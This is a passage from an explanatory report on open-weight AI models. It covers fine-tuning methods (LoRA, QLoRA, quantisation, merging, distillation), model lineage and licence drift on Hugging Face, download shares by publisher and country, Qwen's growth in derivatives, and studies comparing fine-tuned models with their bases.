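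*Learning Rate Matters* (Lee, Ko and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual starting point, in which A holds random numbers and B holds zeros. BA is therefore zero at first, and training begins from exactly the released model. The training program needs gradients and Adam's running averages only for A and B. Afterwards, the trainer can publish the two matrices as an adapter, or add BA to W and publish a complete model that runs as fast as the original.

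Thinking Machines Lab's parameter counts imply that a rank-16 adapter covering all layers of Meta's 8-billion-parameter model Llama-3.1-8B has about 44 million parameters. At two bytes per parameter, the adapter takes up 88 megabytes, compared with 16 gigabytes for the model. One server can keep the model in memory and switch between many such adapters for different customers.

LoRA reduces computation less than it reduces memory use. For one token and one N by N matrix, full fine-tuning takes N² multiplications to run the model, N² to pass the gradient back to earlier layers and N² to find the gradient for the matrix itself. LoRA skips the last step and adds about 6Nr multiplications for its small matrices. With N = 4,096 and rank r = 16, LoRA takes 33.9 million multiplications, about 67% of the 50.3 million that full fine-tuning takes.

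Thinking Machines Lab tested LoRA ranks from 1 to 512 on Llama and Qwen models, with many learning rates for each. LoRA learned as well as full fine-tuning on small and medium-sized datasets, as long as the adapter covered all the layers. Many people follow the original advice to adapt only the attention layers, the parts of the network that relate tokens to one another. An attention-only adapter with 250 million parameters did worse than an adapter with 240 million parameters on the other main layers, so the choice of layers mattered more than the adapter's size.

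An adapter can also be too small for its training data. Earlier research cited by Thinking Machines Lab found that networks can store about two bits of information per parameter, and in the lab's own tests, low-rank adapters fell behind once they had seen enough examples. Large batches (many examples per step) hurt LoRA more than full fine-tuning, whatever the rank. But in reinforcement learning, even rank 1 was enough. The 320,000 answers in the experiment provided about one bit each, far less information than a rank-1 adapter for Llama-3.1-8B can store in its roughly 3 million parameters. A Hugging Face guide, also called *LoRA Without Regret*, shows users of the company's training library how to reproduce the result.

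High ranks may be risky in reinforcement learning. *Structure Over Scale*, a paper for the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, reports that raising the rank past a threshold made training with GRPO collapse suddenly and irrecoverably at moderate batch sizes, but Thinking Machines Lab saw nearly identical results across ranks. Both report that small adapters work, so there is little reason to use large ones for this kind of training.

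Trainers can easily mistake a badly chosen learning rate for a weakness of LoRA. Thinking Machines Lab found that the best rate for LoRA was about ten times the best rate for full fine-tuning. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) used this ratio to train an encoder, a model that labels texts instead of writing them, to recognise unsafe prompts. Ten of the 15 LoRA runs scored below the worst full fine-tuning run. But the best rate for each method was a quarter of the one the researchers had set in advance. On validation data, the lower rate raised LoRA's score by 3.4 percentage points and full fine-tuning's by only 0.2, so the original comparison probably exaggerated LoRA's deficit.

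Claims about improved versions of LoRA have the same problem. Lee and colleagues checked 64 papers on LoRA methods and found that 46 gave results at a single fixed learning rate. They then tuned the settings for plain LoRA and nine variants, for some of which gains of 10% or even 37% had been reported. All ten methods performed within 1–2% of one another. *Learning Rate Scaling across LoRA Ranks and Transfer to Full Finetuning* (2026) reports that changing the rank may require a new search for a learning rate, because the rank, α and the learning rate jointly determine how much training changes the model. A hobbyist with limited computing power is therefore better off trying several learning rates with plain LoRA than looking for a newer variant.

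LoRA and full fine-tuning can produce different models even when their scores are equal. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues, 2025) reports that the two methods leave weight matrices with very different internal structures. A test on the target task might not reveal differences in how the models behave on other tasks.

### QLoRA

With LoRA, all 54 gigabytes of frozen weights still have to fit in memory. QLoRA, which Dettmers and colleagues introduced in 2023, stores these weights at about four bits each and trains an ordinary adapter on top. Each time the program needs a layer, it converts that layer's weights back to 16 bits, does the calculation and discards the converted copy. Gradients pass through the frozen layers to reach the adapter, whose weights stay at higher precision.

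The table compares approximate memory needs for a model with 27 billion parameters. It assumes a rank-16 adapter with 150 million parameters, about the same share of the model as for Llama-3.1-8B. It leaves out the memory for intermediate results, which grows with the length of the texts.

| Method | Model weights | Gradients, optimiser and adapter | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 54 GB | 378 GB | 432 GB |
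| LoRA | 54 GB | 2.4 GB | 56 GB |
| QLoRA | 13.5 GB | 2.4 GB | 16 GB |

QLoRA can fine-tune such a model on a single high-end gaming card, at least with short examples. The repeated conversion takes time, so QLoRA usually trains more slowly than LoRA on a machine that has room for both. Its adapter is also trained with the rounded weights, so if the trainer later adds it to the original 16-bit weights, the model may behave slightly differently than it did in training.

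### Quantisation

Quantisation rounds a finished model's weights to fewer bits and needs no new training examples. At 8 bits per weight, the 54-gigabyte model shrinks to 27 gigabytes, and at 4 bits to 13.5.

Four bits can represent only 16 different values, far too few for all the weights in a model. Kurt (2026), in *Which Quantization Should I Use?*, explains how llama.cpp deals with this. It divides the weights into blocks, typically of 32, and stores a scale s for each block. In the simplest 4-bit format, it replaces each weight w with a whole number q between −8 and 7, and multiplies by s to get an approximate weight back:

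q = round(w / s), ŵ = s × q

If s is 0.08, dividing a weight of 0.30 by s gives 3.75, which rounds to 4. Multiplying by s again gives 0.32. A weight of 0.03 rounds to 0. One unusually large weight requires a large s for its whole block, which makes the rounding coarser for the other 31 weights. Small blocks help because fewer weights are affected. Each extra bit roughly halves the typical rounding error.

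The scales take up space too. A block of 32 four-bit numbers with a 16-bit scale uses 144 bits, or 4.5 per weight, and llama.cpp keeps some sensitive parts of the model at higher precision. Q4_K_M, one of the most popular 4-bit formats, made Kurt's test file 69% smaller, reducing it to about 4.9 bits per weight. A 27-billion-parameter model in that format would need between 16 and 17 gigabytes instead of 13.5.

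Kurt applied 13 formats to the version of Llama-3.1-8B that Meta had trained to follow instructions, and ran the same five tests on each copy. The table shows some of the results. GSM8K is a set of school maths problems, and the speeds are for generating text on a server without a GPU.

| Format | Size reduction | Average of five tests | GSM8K | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit original | – | 69.47 | 77.63 | 2.8 |
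| Q8_0 (8-bit) | 47% | 69.41 | 77.48 | 5.0 |
| Q5_0 (5-bit) | 65% | 69.92 | 79.08 | 6.7 |
| Q4_K_M (4-bit) | 69% | 69.15 | 77.41 | 5.1 |
| Q3_K_S (3-bit) | 77% | 65.49 | 68.31 | 9.9 |

The 5-bit copy's small lead over the original is probably noise, as Kurt says. The loss at four bits is also small enough to be noise, but the 3-bit copy is clearly worse, especially at maths. Another 3-bit format, only slightly larger, averaged 68.78, so a user can't predict how good a copy will be from the number of bits alone.

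Other tests had less favorable results at four bits. *Towards Green AI* (2026) tested older models and found that 8-bit copies were reliable, but that losses at four bits depended heavily on the method and the task. *Benchmarking Post-Training Quantization of Large Language Models under Microscaling Floating Point Formats* (2026) called 4-bit weights alone "a significant challenge" in the number formats it tested, which differ from llama.cpp's. Rounding generally harms larger models less than small ones.

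Reasoning models, which write out long chains of steps before answering, lose more accuracy because small errors can build up. *Quantization Inflates Reasoning* (Lian, Krichene and colleagues, 2026) tested several on AIME, a difficult school mathematics competition. Qwen3-4B scored 76.7% at full precision. Depending on the rounding method, it scored between 50% and 80% at four bits and between 20% and 63% at three bits. The much larger Qwen3-30B scored 86.7% at full precision and at least 83.3% at four bits. The test has only 30 questions, each worth 3.3 points, so small gaps mean little, but a fall from 76.7% to 20% is too large to be chance.

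Lian and colleagues also found that quantised models often write more before they answer. At four bits, Qwen3-4B's reasoning was 5% to 12% longer with the more careful methods and 43% longer with plain rounding. At three bits, it grew to almost four times its normal length with the worst method. The extra text can cancel out the speed gained from smaller weights. On one set of reasoning problems, the full-precision model took 285 seconds and a 4-bit copy took 292.

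Some developers reduce precision much further. *Four weeks of open weights* (2026), a report on new Hugging Face releases, describes Prism ML's Bonsai-27B, which stores its weights at 1.125 bits each. It takes up 3.9 gigabytes and reportedly keeps about 90% of the full-precision scores. Plain rounding would ruin most models at that level, so Prism ML presumably used further training to adapt the weights. Training with simulated rounding also gave promising results in Lian and colleagues' tests, but it takes far more computation than running llama.cpp's conversion program.

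### Merging

Merging combines several fine-tuned versions of a model into one without any training. Hitit, Girrbach and Akata (2025), in *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models*, describe the basic method, task arithmetic. For each fine-tuned model Wᵢ, a program subtracts the original weights W₀ to get a task vector, the list of changes that fine-tuning made. It then adds a weighted sum of these changes to the original:

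ΔWᵢ = Wᵢ − W₀

W_merged = W₀ + λ Σ αᵢ ΔWᵢ

The person merging the models chooses a coefficient αᵢ for each model and an overall scale λ. The table shows three of a model's weights, with α = 0.5 for both fine-tuned versions and λ = 1.

| | Original | Maths version | Medical version | Merged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight 1 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.52 | 0.61 |
| Weight 2 | −0.20 | −0.20 | −0.50 | −0.35 |
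| Weight 3 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.15 |

The two versions changed weight 1 by +0.20 and +0.02. Half of each adds up to +0.11, which raises the weight from 0.50 to 0.61. Only the medical version changed weight 2, so the merged model gets half of that change. The maths version lowered weight 3 by 0.05 and the medical version raised it by 0.15, so the maths change cancels part of the medical one.

TIES is a method for reducing such conflicts. It first drops each model's smallest changes, such as the medical version's +0.02 on weight 1. For each weight, it picks the direction with the larger total and removes changes that go the other way. On weight 3 the total is +0.10, so TIES removes the maths version's −0.05. Finally, it combines the remaining changes. Another method, DARE, drops a share of each model's changes and enlarges the rest to compensate.

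The models must have the same ancestor because the subtraction works only if the weight in a given position has the same role in each model. Swapping two units inside a network, along with all their connections, leaves its behaviour unchanged but moves the weights to different positions. Two networks trained from different random starting weights will arrange their units differently even if they learn the same task, so averaging them position by position mixes unrelated weights. Fine-tuning usually changes the weights too little to disturb the arrangement, so the weights of models descended from one base still correspond by position. Merging models from different bases requires an extra step to match their units, and simple averaging also requires models of the same shape.

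Merging models takes little computation, but merged models often lose the skills that people hoped to combine. Cao, Ran and colleagues formed 25 groups of eight adapted versions of Mistral-7B and merged each group (*An Empirical Study and Theoretical Explanation on Task-Level Model-Merging Collapse*, 2026). In about two-thirds of the groups, the merged model's score fell by more than 30% on at least one task. Only one merged model stayed within 10% of the original models on every task.

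When Cao and colleagues merged eight specialised versions of Qwen2.5-7B by averaging them, accuracy at judging the tone of film reviews fell only from 96.0% to 94.5%. But accuracy on WNLI, which tests whether one sentence follows from another, fell from 78.9% to 19.7%, worse than guessing. TIES, another merging method, did no better on that test.

Cao and colleagues found almost no link between conflicting weight changes and failed merges. The better predictor was how differently the models represented the same text internally. They also proved, under some assumptions, that no merge by weighted averaging can bring the error in these representations below a limit:

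Δ² × d / (2(d + 1))

Δ is the greatest distance between the models' representations, and d is the number of dimensions, which is in the thousands for a language model. The limit is therefore close to Δ²/2, and it grows quickly as the representations move apart. This may explain why methods such as TIES help so little. They resolve conflicts between individual weights, but those conflicts don't seem to be the main cause of failure.

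The survey *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) is more favourable to methods that handle conflicts. It reports that merged models keep their skills best when the sources are similar in size and do related tasks. Hitit and colleagues merged public fine-tuned models with overlapping purposes and got their best results from plain task arithmetic. However, they measured general ability rather than each model's speciality, and a merged model can stay close to its base in general ability while losing the special skills that Cao and colleagues tested.

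### Distillation

In distillation, a stronger model (the teacher) supplies the training examples for a smaller one (the student). Someone collects prompts, sends them to the teacher and saves its answers. They may throw out answers that fail a check, such as wrong solutions to maths problems, before fine-tuning the student on the rest. The training works as it does with human-written examples and can use LoRA. It produces a new set of weights or an adapter for the student, with none of the teacher's weights in it.

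If the teacher writes out its reasoning, the student can learn from the steps as well as the final answer. It can learn from every token of a written solution, whereas reinforcement learning gives it about one bit of information per attempt. Thinking Machines Lab estimates that when answers run to thousands of tokens, supervised training provides about a thousand times as much information per token as reinforcement learning. Distillation can also teach a student to solve problems it never solves by itself, for which reinforcement learning would give it no reward.

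Someone with the teacher's weights can also train the student to match the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token. Customers of a closed model usually can't do this, and many closed developers also hide the model's full reasoning or show only a summary. People still build students from closed teachers. *Four weeks of open weights* describes Qwythos-9B, a 9-billion-parameter model that the developer Empero trained on 500 million tokens of reasoning from Anthropic's Claude Mythos and Claude Fable.

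A set of examples that large could exceed the capacity of a small adapter. By Thinking Machines Lab's rule of thumb, text contains about one bit per token, so the traces hold up to 500 million bits. At two bits per parameter, memorising them would take 250 million parameters, while a rank-16 adapter on a model of similar size has about 44 million. This overstates the capacity needed, because the student has to learn general patterns rather than memorise every trace, but a trainer would still have good reason to choose a higher rank or full fine-tuning.

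The main costs are the fees for the teacher model's answers or the computing to run it, followed by ordinary fine-tuning. The student model copies the teacher's mistakes, especially on questions whose answers can't be checked automatically. It may pick up a confident, step-by-step style without learning to reason reliably on unfamiliar problems.

### One model from release to merge

Researchers have applied most of these methods to Llama-3.1-8B or its instruction-tuned version, so it illustrates how the methods fit together. Meta released the base weights and a version it had fine-tuned to follow instructions. At 16 bits per weight, the instruction-tuned model takes up about 16 gigabytes. Kurt converted it to the GGUF format, ran llama.cpp's program once for each quantisation format and uploaded the copies to Hugging Face. The Q4_K_M copy takes up 4.9 gigabytes, small enough for an ordinary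 laptop.

Few people build on a quantised copy, because the rounding discards information. Someone making a medical version would normally start from the 16-bit weights, or use QLoRA, which makes its own temporary 4-bit version. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) gives the example of IBM's Granite 3.1, which had 146 descendants over five generations. Of its 18 direct descendants, 13 were quantised copies and five were fine-tuned versions. Only two of the 18 had descendants of their own, and both were fine-tuned.

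To make the medical version of Llama, someone might train a rank-16 adapter on a few thousand questions and answers. They could publish the adapter as an 88-megabyte file that users load on top of Meta's weights, or add it to those weights and publish another 16-gigabyte model.

Someone else can then merge the medical version with other models fine-tuned from the same base. Hitit and colleagues did this with 12 public fine-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B made by many different people. They subtracted the base model's weights from those of each version, combined the differences and added the result back to the base. On average over 16 tests, the merged model scored slightly higher than the base but lower than the best of the 12. It is still 16 gigabytes, and another user can quantise it to 4.9 gigabytes and upload that copy too. If each uploader fills in the tags, Hugging Face's family tree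 can show all 12 versions as parents of the merged model, and the merged model as the parent of the quantised copy.

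## Which models are built on and who does the work

Hugging Face builds its family trees from tags in each model's metadata. Someone who fine-tunes Alibaba's Qwen3-8B can add the tag "base_model:finetune:Qwen/Qwen3-8B". To reconstruct a tree, a researcher collects the tags of every public model and draws an arrow from each parent to its child. A model with no parent tag becomes the root of its own tree. A merged model can have several parents, so a family that includes merges is a network rather than a tree.

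If an uploader leaves out the tag, the model and everything made from it drop out of the ancestor's tree and look like a new family. A misleading tag is harder to notice. If someone fine-tunes Unsloth's copy of a Qwen model and names that copy as the base, her model is recorded as a grandchild of Alibaba's original. If she names the original instead, her model is recorded as its child, and Unsloth's part is missing from the record. Counting only direct children credits Unsloth in the first case and Alibaba in the second for the same work. Even accurate tags split up families, because developers often publish each size of a model as a separate base. Laufer and colleagues therefore treat Qwen1.5-0.5B and Qwen1.5-1.8B as unrelated.

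Researchers can check models' origins by hand, but only for a small share of the models on Hugging Face. For *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), Longpre, Akiki and colleagues paid four annotators $25 an hour to look up 2,875 heavily downloaded models in papers and code repositories, because the site's metadata often lacked the details the researchers needed.

### What changes between parent and child

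In 2025, Laufer and colleagues collected the metadata of 1.86 million models and the 1.25 million model cards that existed. They found 191,072 links from a fine-tuned model to its parent, so only about one model in ten had a tag identifying the model it was fine-tuned from. In 40,922 of these links (21%), the parent was itself a fine-tuned model. The longest lines of descent ran to nearly 40 generations, but many family trees consisted mostly of a popular base model and its direct children. FLUX.1-dev, an image generator from Black Forest Labs, had the most children.

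To measure how alike two models are, the researchers turned each model's metadata into a list of numbers, one for each term, such as a licence, language or task. A term gets a higher number if it appears often in that model's metadata and rarely elsewhere. For two lists a and b:

similarity = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

The similarity score is 1 if the two models have the same terms in the same proportions and 0 if they share none. Models from one family were much more alike than models picked at random. But two models fine-tuned from the same parent were also more alike than either was to the parent. If each child changed a few traits at random, it would differ from its parent by one set of changes and from its sibling by two, so siblings would be less alike. The children must therefore tend to change in the same direction.

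Laufer and colleagues suggest that the market and developers' habits push them that way. Another explanation is that training libraries write tags and model cards automatically, so two people who use the same library will upload similar metadata. About 30% of derivatives have a card containing the phrase "automatically generated" or "generated automatically". The study compares only labels and descriptions, and models with identical metadata can behave very differently.

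Licences changed in 14.98% of the 320,065 parent–child links examined, or about 48,000 cases. The researchers looked for the order of the 20 most common licences that best matched the direction of these changes. The best order matched 84% of them, whereas no order would match much more than half if the changes were random. It starts with Google's Gemma licence and two of Meta's Llama licences, which restrict how people may use the models, and puts the permissive MIT and Apache 2.0 licences, which have no such restrictions, further down. The Gemma licence forbids uses such as sexual chatbots and requires anyone who passes on a derivative to include a copy of the Gemma agreement. Yet people who relabel a Gemma derivative most often choose Apache 2.0 or MIT.

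Many of these uploaders are probably breaking the parent model's licence terms. Laufer and colleagues conclude that pressure to be open outweighs fear of enforcement, but some uploaders may pick a familiar licence without reading the original.

Despite this drift, Longpre and colleagues found that models with open-use licences had a somewhat smaller share of downloads in 2025 than before. The share for models with no documented licence rose from 17.3% in the period up to 2022 to 31.2% in 2025. Both findings can be true, because developers may publish base models on stricter terms while the people who modify them drop those terms.

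For languages, a model can have several tags, so Laufer and colleagues measured the change between a parent's set of languages P and a child's set C as:

change = 1 − |P ∩ C| / |P ∪ C|

If the parent lists eight languages and the child lists only English, they share one language out of eight, and the change is 0.875. Derivatives usually listed fewer languages than their parents, and the changes were overwhelmingly towards English. More than 75% of models with any language tag listed English, against 4.4% for Chinese, the next most common. Chinese developers were publishing more and more models, but there was no similar shift towards Chinese. The tags probably exaggerate the loss of other languages, because someone who trains on English examples may list only English even if the model can still answer in French.

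A parent's model card was also about twice as long as its child's on average, a difference of around 5,000 characters. This thinner documentation may help explain another of Longpre and colleagues' findings, that models whose makers had named and published their training data received 79.3% of downloads up to 2022 but 39.8% in 2025. The annotators judged each derivative by the data used to modify it, so a fine-tuned version of a well-documented base counted as undisclosed if its maker said nothing about the fine-tuning data.

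### Who publishes the models people download

Longpre and colleagues used Hugging Face's internal download logs from June 2020 to August 2025. They counted at most one download per user per day and dropped models with fewer than 200 downloads. That left 851,000 models and 2.2 billion downloads, 97.6% of the total. Many of their results count only downloads in a model's first year, to exclude old models that software keeps fetching automatically. This makes their figures much better than the public counter's. Four of the nine authors work at Hugging Face, which explains their access to the logs but also gives them an interest in showing an active community.

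The table shows how downloads divided among types of publisher.

| Publisher | Up to 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companies | 69.2% | 44.9% | 41.7% | 37.0% |
| Unaffiliated users | 16.5% | 34.0% | 39.6% | 38.7% |
| Online communities | 0.0% | 7.9% | 3.8% | 9.6% |
| Universities | 9.6% | 9.1% | 8.5% | 9.2% |
| Non-profits | 4.7% | 4.1% | 6.4% | 5.4% |

The share from unaffiliated users rose from about 17% to 39%, with most of the increase coming by 2023. Longpre and colleagues link the increase to Stable Diffusion, an image generator released in 2022. Thousands of people trained small adapters that made it produce images in a particular style, and published them under their own names. Between 2024 and 2025, the unaffiliated share fell slightly, while the share from online communities grew.

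A few individuals account for much of this share. In the all-time ranking, the account Bingsu has 5.3% of downloads and lllyasviel has 4.7%, each more than Meta's main account. Bingsu's downloads come almost entirely from two repositories. One, adetailer, contains detectors that image-generation software uses to find faces and hands to redraw. The other is a mirror of someone else's object-detection model. Programs download both for their users, who may not know of Bingsu.

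The ranking also credits each download to the account that uploaded the model, and the table appears to do the same. If a hobbyist quantises a Llama model, the hobbyist gets credit for the download, although Meta paid for nearly all the computing. In a separate analysis, Longpre and colleagues credited the maker of the base model instead. The share of downloads going to developers outside the top 20 still rose from 20% to more than half, so repackaging can't explain the whole shift away from large companies.

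### Repackagers such as Unsloth

When a developer releases a large model, other people usually convert it before most users can run it. Unsloth publishes quantised copies and versions prepared for fine-tuning. The account lmstudio-community supplies copies for the desktop program LM Studio, mlx-community converts models for Apple computers, and comfy repackages image and video models for the program ComfyUI.

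Longpre and colleagues found that, among models less than a year old in August 2025, lmstudio-community, comfy and mlx-community together had over 22% of downloads. lmstudio-community alone had 16.4%, more than DeepSeek (9.6%) and Qwen (4.6%) combined. Quantised models rose from 3.8% of all downloads in 2024 to 12.2% in 2025.

These groups matter because models have grown faster than most people's computers. The average downloaded model grew from 827 million parameters in 2023 to 20.8 billion in 2025, but the median rose only from 326 million to 406 million. A few people who download enormous models pull up the average. Most home users have to wait for a quantised copy of a large new model, so repackagers have some influence over which releases spread.

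Companies do this work too. AMD and NVIDIA published more new open models in 2026 than any other American companies, according to 钛媒体's *全球开源AI大洗牌，中国开源模型加速崛起*, a Chinese summary of Hugging Face's summer report. AMD mostly converted models and tuned their performance, presumably to suit its own chips.

### Qwen's lead over Google and Meta

Alibaba's Qwen models now have more derivatives than any other family. Hugging Face counted more than 113,000 in its spring report in March 2026, and 151,448 in its summer report in August, which Constellation Research quotes. The autumn report raised the figure to over 170,000, according to 凤凰网.

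The summer report listed 82,506 derivatives for Google and 2.6 times as many for Qwen as for Meta, which implies about 58,000 for Meta. Qwen led Google and Meta combined by about 8%. Unsloth was the third-largest source, so if Hugging Face counted everyone the same way, it had between 58,000 and 82,506 derivatives, more than Meta. Many of those are built on Unsloth's copies of Qwen models, so Qwen's figure may be too low.

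The number of Qwen derivatives has grown at a fairly steady rate. Hugging Face reported 180 to 210 new ones a day through the first seven months of 2026, and the August and November totals imply at least 170 a day since then. The whole site gained roughly 2,500 public models a day between January and July, so Qwen derivatives made up about 8% of new uploads.

*The ATOM Report* gives a far higher share, with Qwen as the base for 69% of new derivatives in February 2026. It counts only derivatives of about 1,500 prominent language models, and excludes those with five or fewer downloads and copies converted for local use. The 69% may also reflect one busy month, because Alibaba released Qwen3.5 that February. Over the year from spring 2025, Qwen's share was 40% or more.

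Other totals use looser definitions. The spring count rises above 200,000 if it includes every model that tags Qwen. Fortune (2026) reported in August that Alibaba had told journalists Qwen had more than 300,000 derivatives. Hugging Face's own count was half that at the time. Diario TI's *Qwen supera 3.000 millones de descargas* notes that such totals can include quantised copies and merges. Alibaba may also be counting models on other hubs. Hugging Face's count is the better guide to what is on the site, and Alibaba's is best treated as a company claim.

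### From American to Chinese models

American companies dominated the site in its early years. Before late 2022, Google, Meta and OpenAI had between 40% and 60% of downloads, according to Longpre and colleagues. In language models, Europe took the lead after ChatGPT appeared, thanks to the French company Mistral, and the United States regained it with Meta's Llama 3. In March 2025, the American models tracked by *The ATOM Report* still had 177 million cumulative downloads, against 97 million for Chinese ones. Chinese models overtook them in late July, and by March 2026 they had 1.15 billion downloads, against 723 million for American models.

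According to Hugging Face's spring report, Chinese models accounted for 41% of the previous year's downloads. DonanımHaber's *Çin'in açık kaynaklı yapay zekâ stratejisi meyve verdi* puts the American share at 36.5% and describes both figures as covering language models. These shares look very different from those in the other two studies.

| Source | Period | China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
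| Longpre and colleagues | August 2024 to August 2025 | 17.1% | 15.8% |
| Hugging Face, with DonanımHaber's US figure | February 2025 to February 2026 | 41% | 36.5% |
| *The ATOM Report* | November 2023 to March 2026 | 56% | 35% |

Most of the disagreement probably comes from what each source left out. Longpre and colleagues did not assign individuals to countries, for privacy reasons, and many online groups have no country. Together, these individuals and groups made up 57.6% of the downloads in their data. Without them, China's share would be about 40% and America's 37%, almost the same as Hugging Face's figures. *The ATOM Report* excludes search models and image generators, many of them American or European, which favours China. All three sources put China ahead, but only *The ATOM Report* shows a wide lead.

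Derivatives have shifted further toward Chinese models than downloads have. The Decoder's *China captured the global lead in open-weight AI development during 2025* describes a Stanford analysis in which 63% of new fine-tuned models in September 2025 were built on Chinese models. In *The ATOM Report*, China's share of new derivatives rose from 10% in November 2023 to 70% in February 2026, while Europe's fell from a peak of 58% to 4%. Alibaba's Qwen alone had 69% that February, so other Chinese developers had almost none.

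### Why people choose a base

Alibaba has released more than 460 Qwen models, with options for nearly every budget. In February 2026, six small Qwen models, from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, had about as many downloads as six rival developers combined. DeepSeek leads among models above 250 billion parameters but attracts few derivatives. At 16 bytes per parameter, full fine-tuning of its 671-billion-parameter R1 would take almost 11 terabytes of memory, compared with about 10 gigabytes for Qwen3-0.6B. *When Models Meet Users* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a study of 662 discussion threads on Hugging Face, also found that people mostly fine-tune smaller models.

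Licences and access rules also matter. In Liu and colleagues' sample, access and licensing made up 28.3% of the topics in threads about general language models, more than any other subject. Many complaints were about Llama, which users must ask Meta's permission to download. The sample exaggerates the problem somewhat, since seven of the 21 general models were Meta's and only one was Alibaba's. By contrast, over 80% of Chinese models above 20 billion parameters have permissive licences, according to 钛媒体. Meta has since released Muse-Glimmer-30B under Apache 2.0, which suggests that it sees the advantage of permissive licensing. But Llama was the base for 44% of new derivatives in August 2024 despite its licence, so restrictive terms don't stop people from building on a model that is good enough.

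Existing tools favour whichever base is already popular. A new user of Qwen will find quantised copies, tested training settings and other people's adapters. Adapters fit only the model they were trained on, and simple merging requires a common ancestor, so someone who switches to another base loses much of this. Business Standard's *Alibaba's Qwen AI models cross 3 billion downloads, overtake Meta, Google* describes a cycle in which developers make derivatives that attract more developers. This is plausible, but Llama had the same advantage in 2024 and lost its lead within months.

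Frequent releases probably helped Qwen overtake Llama. *The ATOM Report* treats Qwen2.5, released in September 2024, as the turning point, and Alibaba followed it with Qwen3 in April 2025 and Qwen3.5 in February 2026. Hugging Face's spring report similarly credits a run of releases for DeepSeek's staying power. But Gemma 2 and Gemma 3 did little for Google's position, and Llama and Gemma each kept about 10% of new derivatives through a year with few releases.

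Alibaba's models also had to be good to attract developers. On the public rankings used in *The ATOM Report*, the best Chinese open model passed the best American one in December 2024, before China took the lead in downloads. The gap in quality was much smaller than the later gap in use. A slight advantage can win over most developers if most of them pick the best model that fits their hardware.

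### What a count of derivatives leaves out

Derivatives range from medical models that took months of work to the output of a conversion program that ran for five minutes. Software increasingly does the uploading. In September 2026, programs that identified themselves as AI agents created about one in seven new repositories of all kinds, according to 凤凰网. Many derivatives, like most models on the site, have hardly any users.

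Filtering removes some spam, but not all of it. In the data behind *The ATOM Report*, Qwen first became the most popular base in June 2024. The report attributes that spike mostly to spam that got through a filter requiring more than five downloads. Meta led for the rest of 2024.

The count also misses work that people keep private. A company that fine-tunes Qwen on its customer records has no reason to upload the result, and may have good reasons not to. A model can also be widely used without derivatives. DeepSeek's models handled up to 75.6% of the open-model text on OpenRouter in June 2025, although few people were fine-tuning them. Many of DeepSeek's users wanted the original model and paid someone else to run it.

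## What fine-tuning by outsiders has added to performance

Outsiders can make a model much better at a narrow task by fine-tuning it, and since 2025 they have also achieved large gains in mathematics and programming. They have improved general knowledge much less. The clearest results come from universities and companies with many GPUs, not from hobbyists. Tests by Kahana and colleagues showed that a typical upload is worse than the best official version.

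### Copying ChatGPT

In March 2023, researchers at Stanford released Alpaca, a version of Meta's LLaMA that they had fine-tuned on answers from an OpenAI model. Vicuna followed within weeks. Its makers trained it on conversations that ChatGPT users had shared online, and claimed that it reached 90% of ChatGPT's quality. Many people in the industry concluded that closed developers would soon lose their advantage.

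Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues tested that conclusion in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023). They fine-tuned GPT-2 and LLaMA models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT's output, most of it from public conversations. About 70 paid raters then compared these models' answers to 255 prompts with ChatGPT's, without knowing which model had written which. They judged about 70% of the imitation model's answers to be at least as good as ChatGPT's.

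Gudibande and colleagues also ran tests with known answers: MMLU (multiple-choice questions on school and professional subjects), Natural Questions (facts from Wikipedia) and HumanEval (short programming tasks). But on these, the imitation models did no better than the models they started from, and sometimes did worse. More imitation data didn't help. The raters had mostly been responding to style. When asked how one reinforcement-learning algorithm improves on another, the imitation model gave a confident, well-organised answer that was wrong throughout. A rater without expert knowledge could easily miss the errors.

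Imitating ChatGPT on a single task worked much better than imitating it broadly. Gudibande and colleagues had ChatGPT write about 6,000 questions and answers in the style of the Natural Questions benchmark and trained a model only on those. The model's accuracy on the benchmark rose sharply and came close to ChatGPT's. They also found that using a larger base model helped far more than adding imitation data, and advised open developers to focus on building better base models.

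Kahana and colleagues' results support this advice. The best version of Mistral-7B they found scored 80.7% on school mathematics, but Alibaba's official Qwen2.5-3B, which came out a year after Mistral-7B, scored 83.5% with fewer than half the parameters. Someone using Mistral-7B for mathematics would have gained more by switching to the newer model than by finding the best fine-tuned version of the old one.

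### 310 adapters against GPT-4

A year later, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2024) published *LoRA Land*, the largest comparison of fine-tuned models with their bases. They trained a separate adapter for each of ten base models on each of 31 tasks, 310 in all. The researchers worked at Predibase, which sells fine-tuning tools. All the base models had 8.5 billion parameters or fewer, and each training run fitted on one 24-gigabyte GPU, which a hobbyist could afford to rent.

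Of the 310 adapted models, 301 beat their base model and 224 beat GPT-4. The average score rose from 30.1 to 68.8 out of 100, compared with 66.1 for GPT-4. The table shows some of the tasks, with the best of the ten models in each column. For the legal clauses and database queries, the score measures how closely the output matches the wording of a reference answer.

| Task | Best base model | Best adapted model | GPT-4 |
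|---|---|---|---|
| Tone of tweets about COVID-19 | 32.2 | 84.3 | 30.9 |
| Classifying legal clauses | 15.8 | 68.3 | 30.5 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 36.4 | 56.9 | 37.3 |
| Writing database queries | 30.1 | 89.8 | 90.9 |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 50.6 | 58.9 | 77.4 |
| Programming (HumanEval) | 20.1 | 43.3 | 82.9 |
| Average of all 31 tasks | 50.6 | 75.6 | 66.1 |

Predibase advertised a 10-point lead over GPT-4. That figure, from the last row, uses the best of ten models on each task. The average adapted model led by only 2.7 points. Much of the difference came from the choice of base model, since using the best one, Zephyr-7B, for every task would have given a lead of 8.1 points.

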